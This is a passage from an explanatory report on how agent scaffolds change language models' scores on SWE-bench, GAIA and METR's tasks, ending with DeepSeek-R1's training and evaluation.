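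That last condition probably matters most. Davidson and colleagues suspected that gains shrink when people combine several techniques on the same task, but had too little data to check. If post-training and a scaffold correct some of the same mistakes, whichever is added second will appear to help less, and in METR's experiment the scaffold was always added second. The overlap may be only partial. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to reproduce the benefits of a scaffold performed worse than scaffolded models of the same size, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap.

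## Software repair: one model in many scaffolds on SWE-bench

METR tested a handful of scaffolds, but programmers have tried dozens on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, many of them built around the same few commercial models. The SWE-bench results show much more broadly how much a model's score changes when only the scaffold changes, although nobody planned them as a single experiment.

### One bug, one answer

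*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) collects 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each problem, the model receives an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and the project's code as it stood before the developers dealt with the issue. The model must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. On average, an issue is 195 words long, a project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' own solution changes about 33 lines.

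A patch succeeds only if it passes every hidden test. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The score does not depend on how the patch was produced.

The original experiments used no loop. A keyword search picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model read them and wrote one patch. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. The search was partly responsible, since in one setting it missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had edited, it still resolved only 4.8%. Removing all code more than 15 lines from the edits raised this to 5.9%. With the keyword search, fewer than half of its patches could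 be applied to the code. The model had one try and could not run anything, so it got no feedback when a patch failed to apply.

Later work mostly uses two subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 relatively self-contained bugs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that passed a review by 93 software developers, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The developers reviewed 1,699 problems, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. One test required the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the subset.

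### An interface designed for models

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop and tried to make the computer easier for it to use. A Linux shell, which runs typed commands, suits experienced people well enough but was harder for the model. To change a few lines in the middle of a file, the model had to rewrite the whole file or compose an awkward search-and-replace command, and the shell printed nothing when the change worked.

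SWE-agent added a file viewer that shows 100 numbered lines at a time. Its editing command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text, then displays the result. If the edit would introduce a serious error such as wrong indentation, the scaffold rejects it and explains why. Searches return at most 50 results, and a search with more matches returns only a request for a more specific query. The scaffold shortens all but the last five command outputs in the history to one line each. When a command prints nothing, as happened with the successful correction in the guest-list example, the scaffold adds a sentence saying that the command ran.

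With retrieved files and a single patch, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.7% of Lite. A loop did better, especially when the prompt included a demonstration of a solved problem:

| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | No demonstration | Demonstration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loop with a plain shell | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 16.3% | 18.0% |

Yang and colleagues report that their interface added 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to a plain shell without one. The interface added 7 points when both had the demonstration and 9 when neither did. Moving from a single patch to a plain loop with a demonstration added about 8 points, so the loop and the interface added roughly the same amount.

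They also removed or changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Change | Score on Lite |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Viewer shows only 30 lines | 14.3% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |

A three-point difference on Lite is nine bugs, so the smaller differences could be chance. The editing command clearly mattered. The most surprising result is that one-by-one search did worse than no special search at all, since ordinary code editors search that way. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or fill its context, whereas a person would have skimmed and moved on.

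None of these features is specific to particular bugs. In that sense the scaffold contained little skill at the task, as step 1 of the latent agency argument requires. But it did contain much knowledge about how GPT-4 Turbo goes wrong, which Yang and colleagues gained by watching the model work and trying different settings. That knowledge carried over to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose score rose from 4.3% with retrieved files to 13.0% in SWE-agent. However, they found that Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder performed poorly in the loop.

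Even with this help, persistence was a problem. More than half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark included at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually working, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved Lite bugs. In about half of the unsolved cases, though, the model had written a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which looks more like a lack of competence than of persistence.

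### Repair without an agent

Two months after SWE-agent appeared, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether bug repair needed an agent in the first place. Their scaffold takes every bug through the same steps:

1. Show the model a list of the project's folders and files, and ask which files probably need changes. Combine its answer with a search for code similar to the issue, and keep three files.
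2. Show it the names of the classes and functions in those files, and ask which are relevant.
3. Show it the relevant code and ask where to edit. Collect four answers.
4. Ask for ten patches for each answer, which makes 40.
5. Ask for 40 tests that reproduce the bug, run them on the original code, and choose the most common one that works.
6. Run the project's existing tests and the new test on the patches, discard the ones that do badly, and submit the most common patch that remains.

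In the Agentless scaffold, the model makes many judgments, but it is not an agent because it never chooses the next step. It can't ask for another file, or look at a failed test and revise its patch.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. The same model in SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless beat every open-source agent that Xia and colleagues compared it with, although the closest, AutoCodeRover-v2, reached 30.7% with the same model. Several commercial systems did better, the best resolving 43%. One of these, MentatBot, is an agent that also used GPT-4o, and it resolved 38%.

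Xia and colleagues argue that agents of the time went wrong because the model had too many possible actions and was poor at detecting its mistakes. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, and an early error could mislead the model for the rest of it. This fits the failed edits in SWE-agent and the loops of 2023. But Agentless also had an advantage unrelated to autonomy, since it could choose from 40 patches while SWE-agent submitted the one it ended up with. Its method of choosing was fairly rough. It produced a usable-looking test for 213 of the 300 bugs, but the developers' correct fix passed only 94 of those tests. Still, some of the 14-point difference probably came from having more attempts.

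*Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) describes Agentless as having "no autonomy" but still calls it an AI software engineer. That label is reasonable, since SWE-bench's hidden tests check only the patch. A high score is therefore evidence of agency only if the scaffold left the important decisions to the model, and Agentless never let the model decide what to do next.

GPT-4o fixed almost a third of these bugs when ordinary code in Agentless arranged the work, but far fewer when it had to direct the work itself in SWE-agent. It had skills that it could not fully use when working autonomously, which counts against the view that it needed only a loop to become an agent. Agentless also poses a problem for developers, because withholding autonomy from a model does not prevent people from automating a job if they can list its steps in advance. Bug repair suits this approach because most bugs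 need roughly the same steps.

### A hundred lines of Python

In 2025, SWE-agent's developers released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the viewer, the editing command and the error check and gives the model only a shell. According to its documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the model receives the complete history, and every command runs separately. The central loop is about 100 lines long, but Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole program at about 9,000.

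Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 64.9% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold, which is close to the plain-shell loop in which GPT-4 Turbo resolved 11% of SWE-bench Lite. The two subsets differ, but GPT-4o scored similarly on both in Agentless, so easier bugs can't explain much of the improvement.

A June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%, with mini-SWE-agent near the top at 76.8%. The spread has apparently shrunk from 20 points to about 4.

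These ranges aren't fully comparable because each mixes model versions. The 73.2% score is for Opus 4, while the other two Opus scores are for Opus 4.5. The 33.6% score comes from a June 2024 entry, while other Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries used the October 2024 version of the model. Without the June entry, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet range is 49.0% to 53.6%, hardly wider than the Opus range. But all the scaffolds in that narrower range are fairly elaborate, so it doesn't show how the model would do with little scaffolding.

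It is more useful to compare mini-SWE-agent with the best other open scaffold listed for the same model:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best other open scaffold | Gap in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium reasoning | 74.4% | 77.6% | 3.2 | 13% |
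| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% |

The last column divides the gap by mini-SWE-agent's failure rate, because a better scaffold can add less when the model already solves most of the bugs. By this measure, the elaborate scaffolds helped Claude Sonnet 4 almost as much as they helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the clearest drop came with Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled experiment and that the entries differ in settings such as the amount of reasoning. The gap probably narrowed, but more gradually than the headline ranges suggest.

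Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in Anthropic's own unpublished scaffold, so a different scaffold could still improve its score. More recent results favor mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The commercial agents finished in about a quarter of the time and cost roughly half as much or less, so they may have scored lower because they stopped sooner. That explanation is less plausible for the coding agent from the company Factory, which, with GPT-5.5, took about as long as mini-SWE-agent and scored 76.2%.

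Scaffolds still matter in general. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of varied command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds each. The median spread between scaffolds was 13.6 points. If recent models had acquired a general ability to work in any scaffold, that spread should have been small too.

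### Better reasoning, agent training or memory

The gap may have narrowed because models became better at reasoning and no longer needed a special editor or a reminder that a command with no output had worked. A rival explanation is that developers had begun to train their models as coding agents in similar loops, so the models were already suited to this one.

The people who built both scaffolds seem to favor a mixture of the two. In *Show HN* (2025), a Hacker News post, the SWE-agent team recalled that early models would rerun a failed command unchanged, or assume a command had never run if it printed nothing. Scaffolds became complicated to work around such errors. By 2025, the team wrote, companies had invested heavily in making their models good agents, and most of the workarounds were no longer needed.

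The two readings overlap, since agent training is one way a model can acquire skill. The narrowing gap can't show whether models would have acquired the skill without that training, because the models with the smallest gaps are recent commercial ones, which are also the most likely to have had extensive agent training.

An experiment by the company Moonshot AI comes closer to separating them. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model trained on the individual steps of an Agentless-style pipeline. The model learned to locate bugs, repair code and reflect on its own work, and these skills made it efficient to adapt to SWE-agent's open-ended loop. Training on the steps evidently supplied much of what an agent needs. But the developers still gave the model further training for the loop, so the result fits the view that agency can be trained quickly better than the view that it requires only a scaffold.

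A more decisive test would run one strong reasoning model, before and after agent training, in mini-SWE-agent, in a richer interface such as SWE-agent's, and in Agentless. If reasoning is enough, the version without agent training should already do well in mini-SWE-agent and gain little from the other two. If agent training closed the gap, that version should do much better in Agentless than in the bare loop, as GPT-4o did in SWE-agent, and the training should remove most of the difference. The test would have to allow equal numbers of attempts and use bugs newer than the model's training data.

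The age of the bugs matters because models may remember the answers. The code in SWE-bench and the developers' fixes are both public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced a problem's description and the correct patch from the problem's ID alone. A model that remembers a fix has little need to search the project or test its work, so memory could raise the scores and narrow the gap between scaffolds.

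OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably. The engineers judged 59.4% of them so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

By September 1, 2026, ten models had scored above 90% in mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 problems, so even a perfect scaffold could add only three points to the best score. OpenAI's reviewers had found about 82 of the problems flawed, and Opus 5 must have passed at least about 67 of those. It may have guessed what the hidden tests wanted, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic, but an obvious possibility is that it remembered the solutions from training. Vals AI has archived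 the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

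## Controlled comparisons of agent scaffolds in 2026

Several researchers in 2026 set out to compare scaffolds by giving the same models the same tasks in each one, unlike the teams behind the SWE-bench leaderboard entries. Their conclusions still range from saying that the scaffold hardly matters to saying that it matters more than the model, mostly because they compared different things.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

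Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds and publicly registered the hypotheses before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants with short answers that software can check, but finding an answer may require web searches, calculations and reading an attached file. Starace used 53 of the easiest questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

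The scaffolds were:

- **ReAct**, the loop of thought, action and observation that AutoGPT also followed.
- **Planner-actor-rater.** The model writes a few next steps without using tools, then carries them out, then judges its own answer. If it rejects the answer, it revises the plan and tries again.
- **Planner-then-executor.** The model writes a complete plan without using tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out, and there is no second round of planning.

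Starace predicted that:

1. The choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more.
2. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, would be less sensitive to the scaffold than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.
3. Planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1.
4. Planner-then-executor would do best on questions with attached files.

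The first prediction held, since Haiku's Level 1 score varied by more than 20 points. The fourth failed. The third held fairly well for the Claude models, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained too little from planner-actor-rater on Level 2 to rule out chance. These are the Level 2 scores:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 |
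| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one treats a software fault. Anthropic's service began to return an error code that Anthropic's software library could not read, which spoiled 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The table excludes those attempts. If they count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. That is probably too low, because the fault had nothing to do with how the scaffolds organize the work. But 28 may be too high. The fault arose when a model tried to fetch a web page, so it may have struck more often on questions that were hard to research, and the lost attempts might have succeeded less often than the others.

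### Were stronger models less sensitive?

On Level 1, with the faulty attempts excluded, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 also had small gaps. On Level 2, Opus had the largest gap, and Starace rejected the prediction that stronger models would have smaller gaps.

Starace offers two explanations. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused on hard questions. Or the small gaps on Level 1 may be a ceiling effect, since Opus already scored 83% there with ReAct and had little room to improve. The data cannot distinguish between them.

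A third possibility is that the difference in tools affected the scores. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. ReAct had neither, and used a web browser that the model had to operate page by page. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore tests the tools as well as the loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their Level 2 scores differed by only 1 point for Opus, 4 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku. Within the Claude family, this is much closer to the original prediction and suggests that much of the 28-point gap for Opus may come from the search tool. The pattern doesn't hold across companies, though, because Gemini's scores in the same two scaffolds differed by 11 points.

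Planner-then-executor was Gemini's best scaffold and Haiku's worst. Starace did not test why, but Haiku may have written poor plans and needed the rater to send it back for another try, while Gemini's plans were good enough to follow without interruption.

On Level 2, models in the two planning scaffolds averaged 9 and 6 tool calls per attempt, compared with 22 in ReAct. When a tool returned an error, models in the planning scaffolds still reached the right answer 57% and 51% of the time, compared with 38% in ReAct.

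These results may not apply to models that reason at length before they act. Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off because the cost was hard to predict. A separate planning step may help more when the model has no other chance to think ahead.

### METR tests Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, than Starace put into a few short prompts. Critics suspected that METR's general scaffolds made models look weaker than they were in its evaluations. In February 2026, METR checked this by comparing time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the agent completes half the time.

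METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold that METR had built for reasoning models. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to compare and rate the proposals. It then runs only the highest-rated action. Triframe resembles the scaffold in METR's GPT-4 experiment that chose among eight proposals, except that the model rates the proposals itself, so METR did not have to train a separate rating model. Starace based planner-actor-rater loosely on Triframe, but its rater judges a finished answer instead of choosing between actions.

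METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It reports the results as percentages of bootstrap samples. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. Each of the many samples is drawn at random from the original tasks, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. METR recalculates both time horizons for each sample and counts how often each scaffold has the longer one.

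Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe came out ahead in most samples. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant only if one side wins at least 97.5% of the samples, and neither result comes near that. These percentages don't measure the size of a difference. A scaffold that is always slightly better would win 100% of the samples, while one that is much better on a few tasks might win only 80%. METR concludes that the commercial scaffolds don't make a huge difference for these two models, which doesn't rule out a moderate one.

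METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the commercial scaffolds. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the time horizon. METR also corrected some scores after finding that the checking software had rejected right answers over extra spaces or line breaks.

Some of the remaining mistakes came from design choices that make sense in a commercial product. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products usually have a person checking in on the work, while METR's tasks require the agent to finish alone.

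METR also chose its baselines well, comparing each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to work better for that model. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### Why the estimates disagree

Two other studies appear to contradict each other. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) attributed 2.7% of the variation to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold.

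Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in results, but its effect looks smaller than it is because they analysed individual attempts, each of which either solved the task or failed. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation and differences between runs on the same task for 65%. The model, the scaffold and their interaction together accounted for 3.3%. Of that 3.3%, about 80% came from the model and about 9% from the scaffold, which is not far from the 81% and 14% that Bulut found on SWE-bench Verified.

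These shares depend heavily on the range of models. The table below gives the remainder from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and the results of applying the squared-effects calculation from the invented two-by-two example to two other sets of scores. The Starace rows use the Level 2 scores above. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Scores | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
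| Dan and colleagues, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Starace, all five models | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Starace, without Haiku | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Haiku scored far below the other models on GAIA. The model appears to matter almost six times as much as the scaffold when Haiku is included, but the scaffold appears to matter more than twice as much as the model when it is excluded. The share of variation attributed to each therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared, and is not a general measure of where agents get their ability.

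For the experiment in the last row, Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard, and scaffolds that differed widely. The weakest scaffold had no way to retry a failed tool call and never shortened the history, while the strongest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, moving from the weakest scaffold to the strongest added between 8.5 and 13 points. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that programmers already use, so no deliberately weak scaffold widened the range. Two of their three models also solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise their scores.

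Gundlach and colleagues used a different kind of baseline, with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues launched the leaderboard in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) with 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks covering programming, science, web browsing and customer service. It usually compares a scaffold made for the benchmark with a generalist one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the bugs in a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline.

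They also controlled for cost by first predicting each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the model did. This measures whether the scaffold or the model matters more for performance at a given price. If better models tend to cost more, the analysis attributes part of their advantage to price. A scaffold that matches another's accuracy for much less money will look far better in this analysis, but no better in that of Dan and colleagues.

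The method probably favors scaffolds in another way, because most of them appear on only one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that the data can't separate such a scaffold's general quality from how well it suits that benchmark. A specialist scaffold's estimated effect can therefore include its fit to a single benchmark, while each model's effect has to be the same on all benchmarks.

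Broken scaffolds can add to the differences. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI removed one option from its interface for two of its models, which stopped several scaffolds from working with those models. They also excluded a customer-service scaffold after discovering that its worked examples leaked test data. Such faults can make a scaffold look much worse or much better than it is. A working scaffold may also suit a model badly. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 67% of a set of customer-service tasks with a standard format for tool requests and 40% with ReAct, but the set had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks.

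### Similar scores at very different costs

Scaffolds seem to differ more consistently in cost than in accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5 solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
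| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Success rates differ by 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks even an 8-point difference could be due to chance. Tokens per solved task differ about 40-fold.

That figure is uncertain because the scaffolds counted their own tokens, and Vats and Golev say that differences in counting may explain part of the gap. Goose's total for Qwen averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a scaffold that has to send the model its instructions and history each time. Dan and colleagues found a smaller gap for Kimi K3, which used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a scaffold called Pi. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold.

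These differences matter for the claim that anyone can cheaply turn a reasoning model into an agent, because an outsider's scaffold may nearly match a good one's success rate but cost many times as much to run.

### When the best scaffold depends on the model

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest reversals in model rankings. It tested five recent models in four scaffolds, and also tested Claude and GPT in their companies' own scaffolds. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 49%. In Pi, Claude solved 30% and GPT solved 60%. The study ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck, but a 38-point change in the gap between Claude and GPT is unlikely to be.

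The companies' own scaffolds were not reliably the best. GPT did not get its highest score with Codex on any of the three benchmarks, and Claude got its highest score with Claude Code on two. This fits METR's result with earlier models.

Small details partly explain the reversals. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting until the whole task runs out of time. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its commands in Pi. Kimi K3 was less careful. In a task that required moving text in an image, it started the image editor without telling it to close afterwards. In Pi, the command hung and Kimi received nothing more before the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the mistake, found that the editor had already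 saved the image, checked the image and finished the task.

As in the guest-list example, the scaffold passed on the error and the model worked out how to recover. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' view that recovery is a property of the scaffold. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the model decided how to respond to 180 of 192 signs of failure without prompting from the scaffold.

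A scaffold can also stop a model too early. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. It did this in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending an editing command without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. The OpenHands rule saves money on runs that are making no progress, but it can make a model look less persistent than it would be with a clearer error message or a different tool.

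### Almost all of these models had agent training

The models in these studies are mostly recent commercial models or open-weight models that their developers promote for agent work. In the invented two-by-two table, the studies cover many more scaffolds in the row for agent-trained models but leave the row for reasoning models without agent training almost empty. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes a few older models such as DeepSeek R1, but Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of models and scaffolds combines them with the rest.

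The results therefore measure how sensitive trained agents are to their scaffolds. As with the narrowing gap on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5's similar results in ReAct and Claude Code could come from better reasoning or from agent training. A large gap is just as hard to interpret, because the better scaffold may supply an ability the model lacks, or the worse one may interfere with an ability it has, as Pi did with Kimi.

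Training can also change which scaffolds suit a model. Li and colleagues cite a system called Polar, which used reinforcement learning to train the same model inside different scaffolds. Training raised the model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold from its own developer, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The gain was probably larger in Codex because the model was already used to Qwen Code. A poor score in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore reflect a gap in training that a developer could fix, even when the model's weights, the task and the tools allowed a better result.

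METR's comparison supports one part of the latent agency argument, the claim that scaffolds take little work to write. With Opus 4.5, plain ReAct did about as well as a commercial product that Anthropic designed for its own models. Once a model has had enough agent training, an outsider may need very little else to run it autonomously.

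## DeepSeek-R1: a strong reasoner with little agent training

Few developers publish enough about a leading reasoning model's training to show how much of it involved acting. The Chinese company DeepSeek published this much about R1, an open-weight model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 extensively on mathematics and programming problems but very little on using tools, so R1 comes close to the case missing from the comparisons above, a reasoning model without agent training. DeepSeek had also released V3, a chat model made from the same base model, and comparing the two gives some idea of what reasoning training adds to an agent.

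### Rewards for right answers

The shared base model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly from web pages and e-books, with a good deal of mathematics and code among them. DeepSeek's researchers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they first turned this base into an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, each with a chain of thought. Software then gave every answer a reward *r* for reaching the correct result in the required format. The training made an answer more or less likely according to its "advantage", which compares it with the other answers to the same problem:

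*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r*)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

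This raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, because answers that included checking were more often right.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, trained on about 800,000 sample answers, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

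Very little of this training resembled an agent's work. The reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The closest to agent training were 8,000 bugs from GitHub, each with a description, the faulty code and tests that the corrected code had to pass. The tests ran after the model had answered, to score its answer. The 800,000 sample answers averaged 1.0 exchanges with a user, or 1.1 for code, whereas an agent may need dozens of turns to finish a task.

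DeepSeek's researchers wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. They expected the next version to use tools, since building an environment for practising with them was "not hard".

### 35 minutes against 33

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, covers 76 tasks that take skilled people between five minutes and eight hours. The tasks involve software engineering, cyberattacks, AI research and the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. METR ran R1 in Triframe, its scaffold for choosing among several proposed actions. R1 had no built-in format for requesting tools, so METR told it to write each command in a marked block of code. The scaffold ran only the first block and left R1's chain of thought out of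 the history. METR spent less than a week choosing these settings, using a separate set of tasks.

METR fitted an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures and defined the time horizon as the task length at which the curve gave a 50% chance of success. It gave each task in a group of similar tasks less weight, so nine variants of one problem counted as much as three unrelated problems. R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's slightly under 33.

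That difference looks tiny beside the ones in DeepSeek's own tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | Solve a mathematics problem | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Write a program for a competition problem | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, in Agentless | Fill in the steps of a fixed repair procedure | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| METR's tasks, in Triframe | Choose and carry out its own actions | 33 min | 35 min |

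Some of what R1 lacked on METR's tasks was probably competence at the individual steps, so its results there don't simply show that reasoning training improves answers but not agency. In the third row, R1 gained only 7 points with Agentless, which requires no agency, so acting badly can't explain the small gain. Skill at short competition problems evidently carries over poorly to large, unfamiliar programs, even when somebody else has arranged the work.

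A second evaluation, on six machine-learning research problems, gave much the same result. METR simulated a longer time budget by giving R1 repeated half-hour attempts and keeping the best one. With 16 hours, or 32 attempts, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did with one hour. It was only marginally better than V3.

The comparison may still understate what reasoning adds, because V3 had probably practised more with tools. DeepSeek offered a built-in way for V3 to request tools, which R1 lacked. If V3 did have more practice, R1's weaker preparation for acting could have partly offset its better reasoning. METR didn't use V3's tool format, but earlier practice with it could have helped V3 anyway.

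The absolute scores, unlike the gap, count against the view that a model needs extensive agent training before it can act at all. R1 had almost no agent training, yet it finished half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 35 minutes, using a scaffold that METR had adapted in under a week. METR put that at roughly the level of the best models of September 2024. V3's score is also evidence against the view, since METR thought V3 had not been trained as an agent either.

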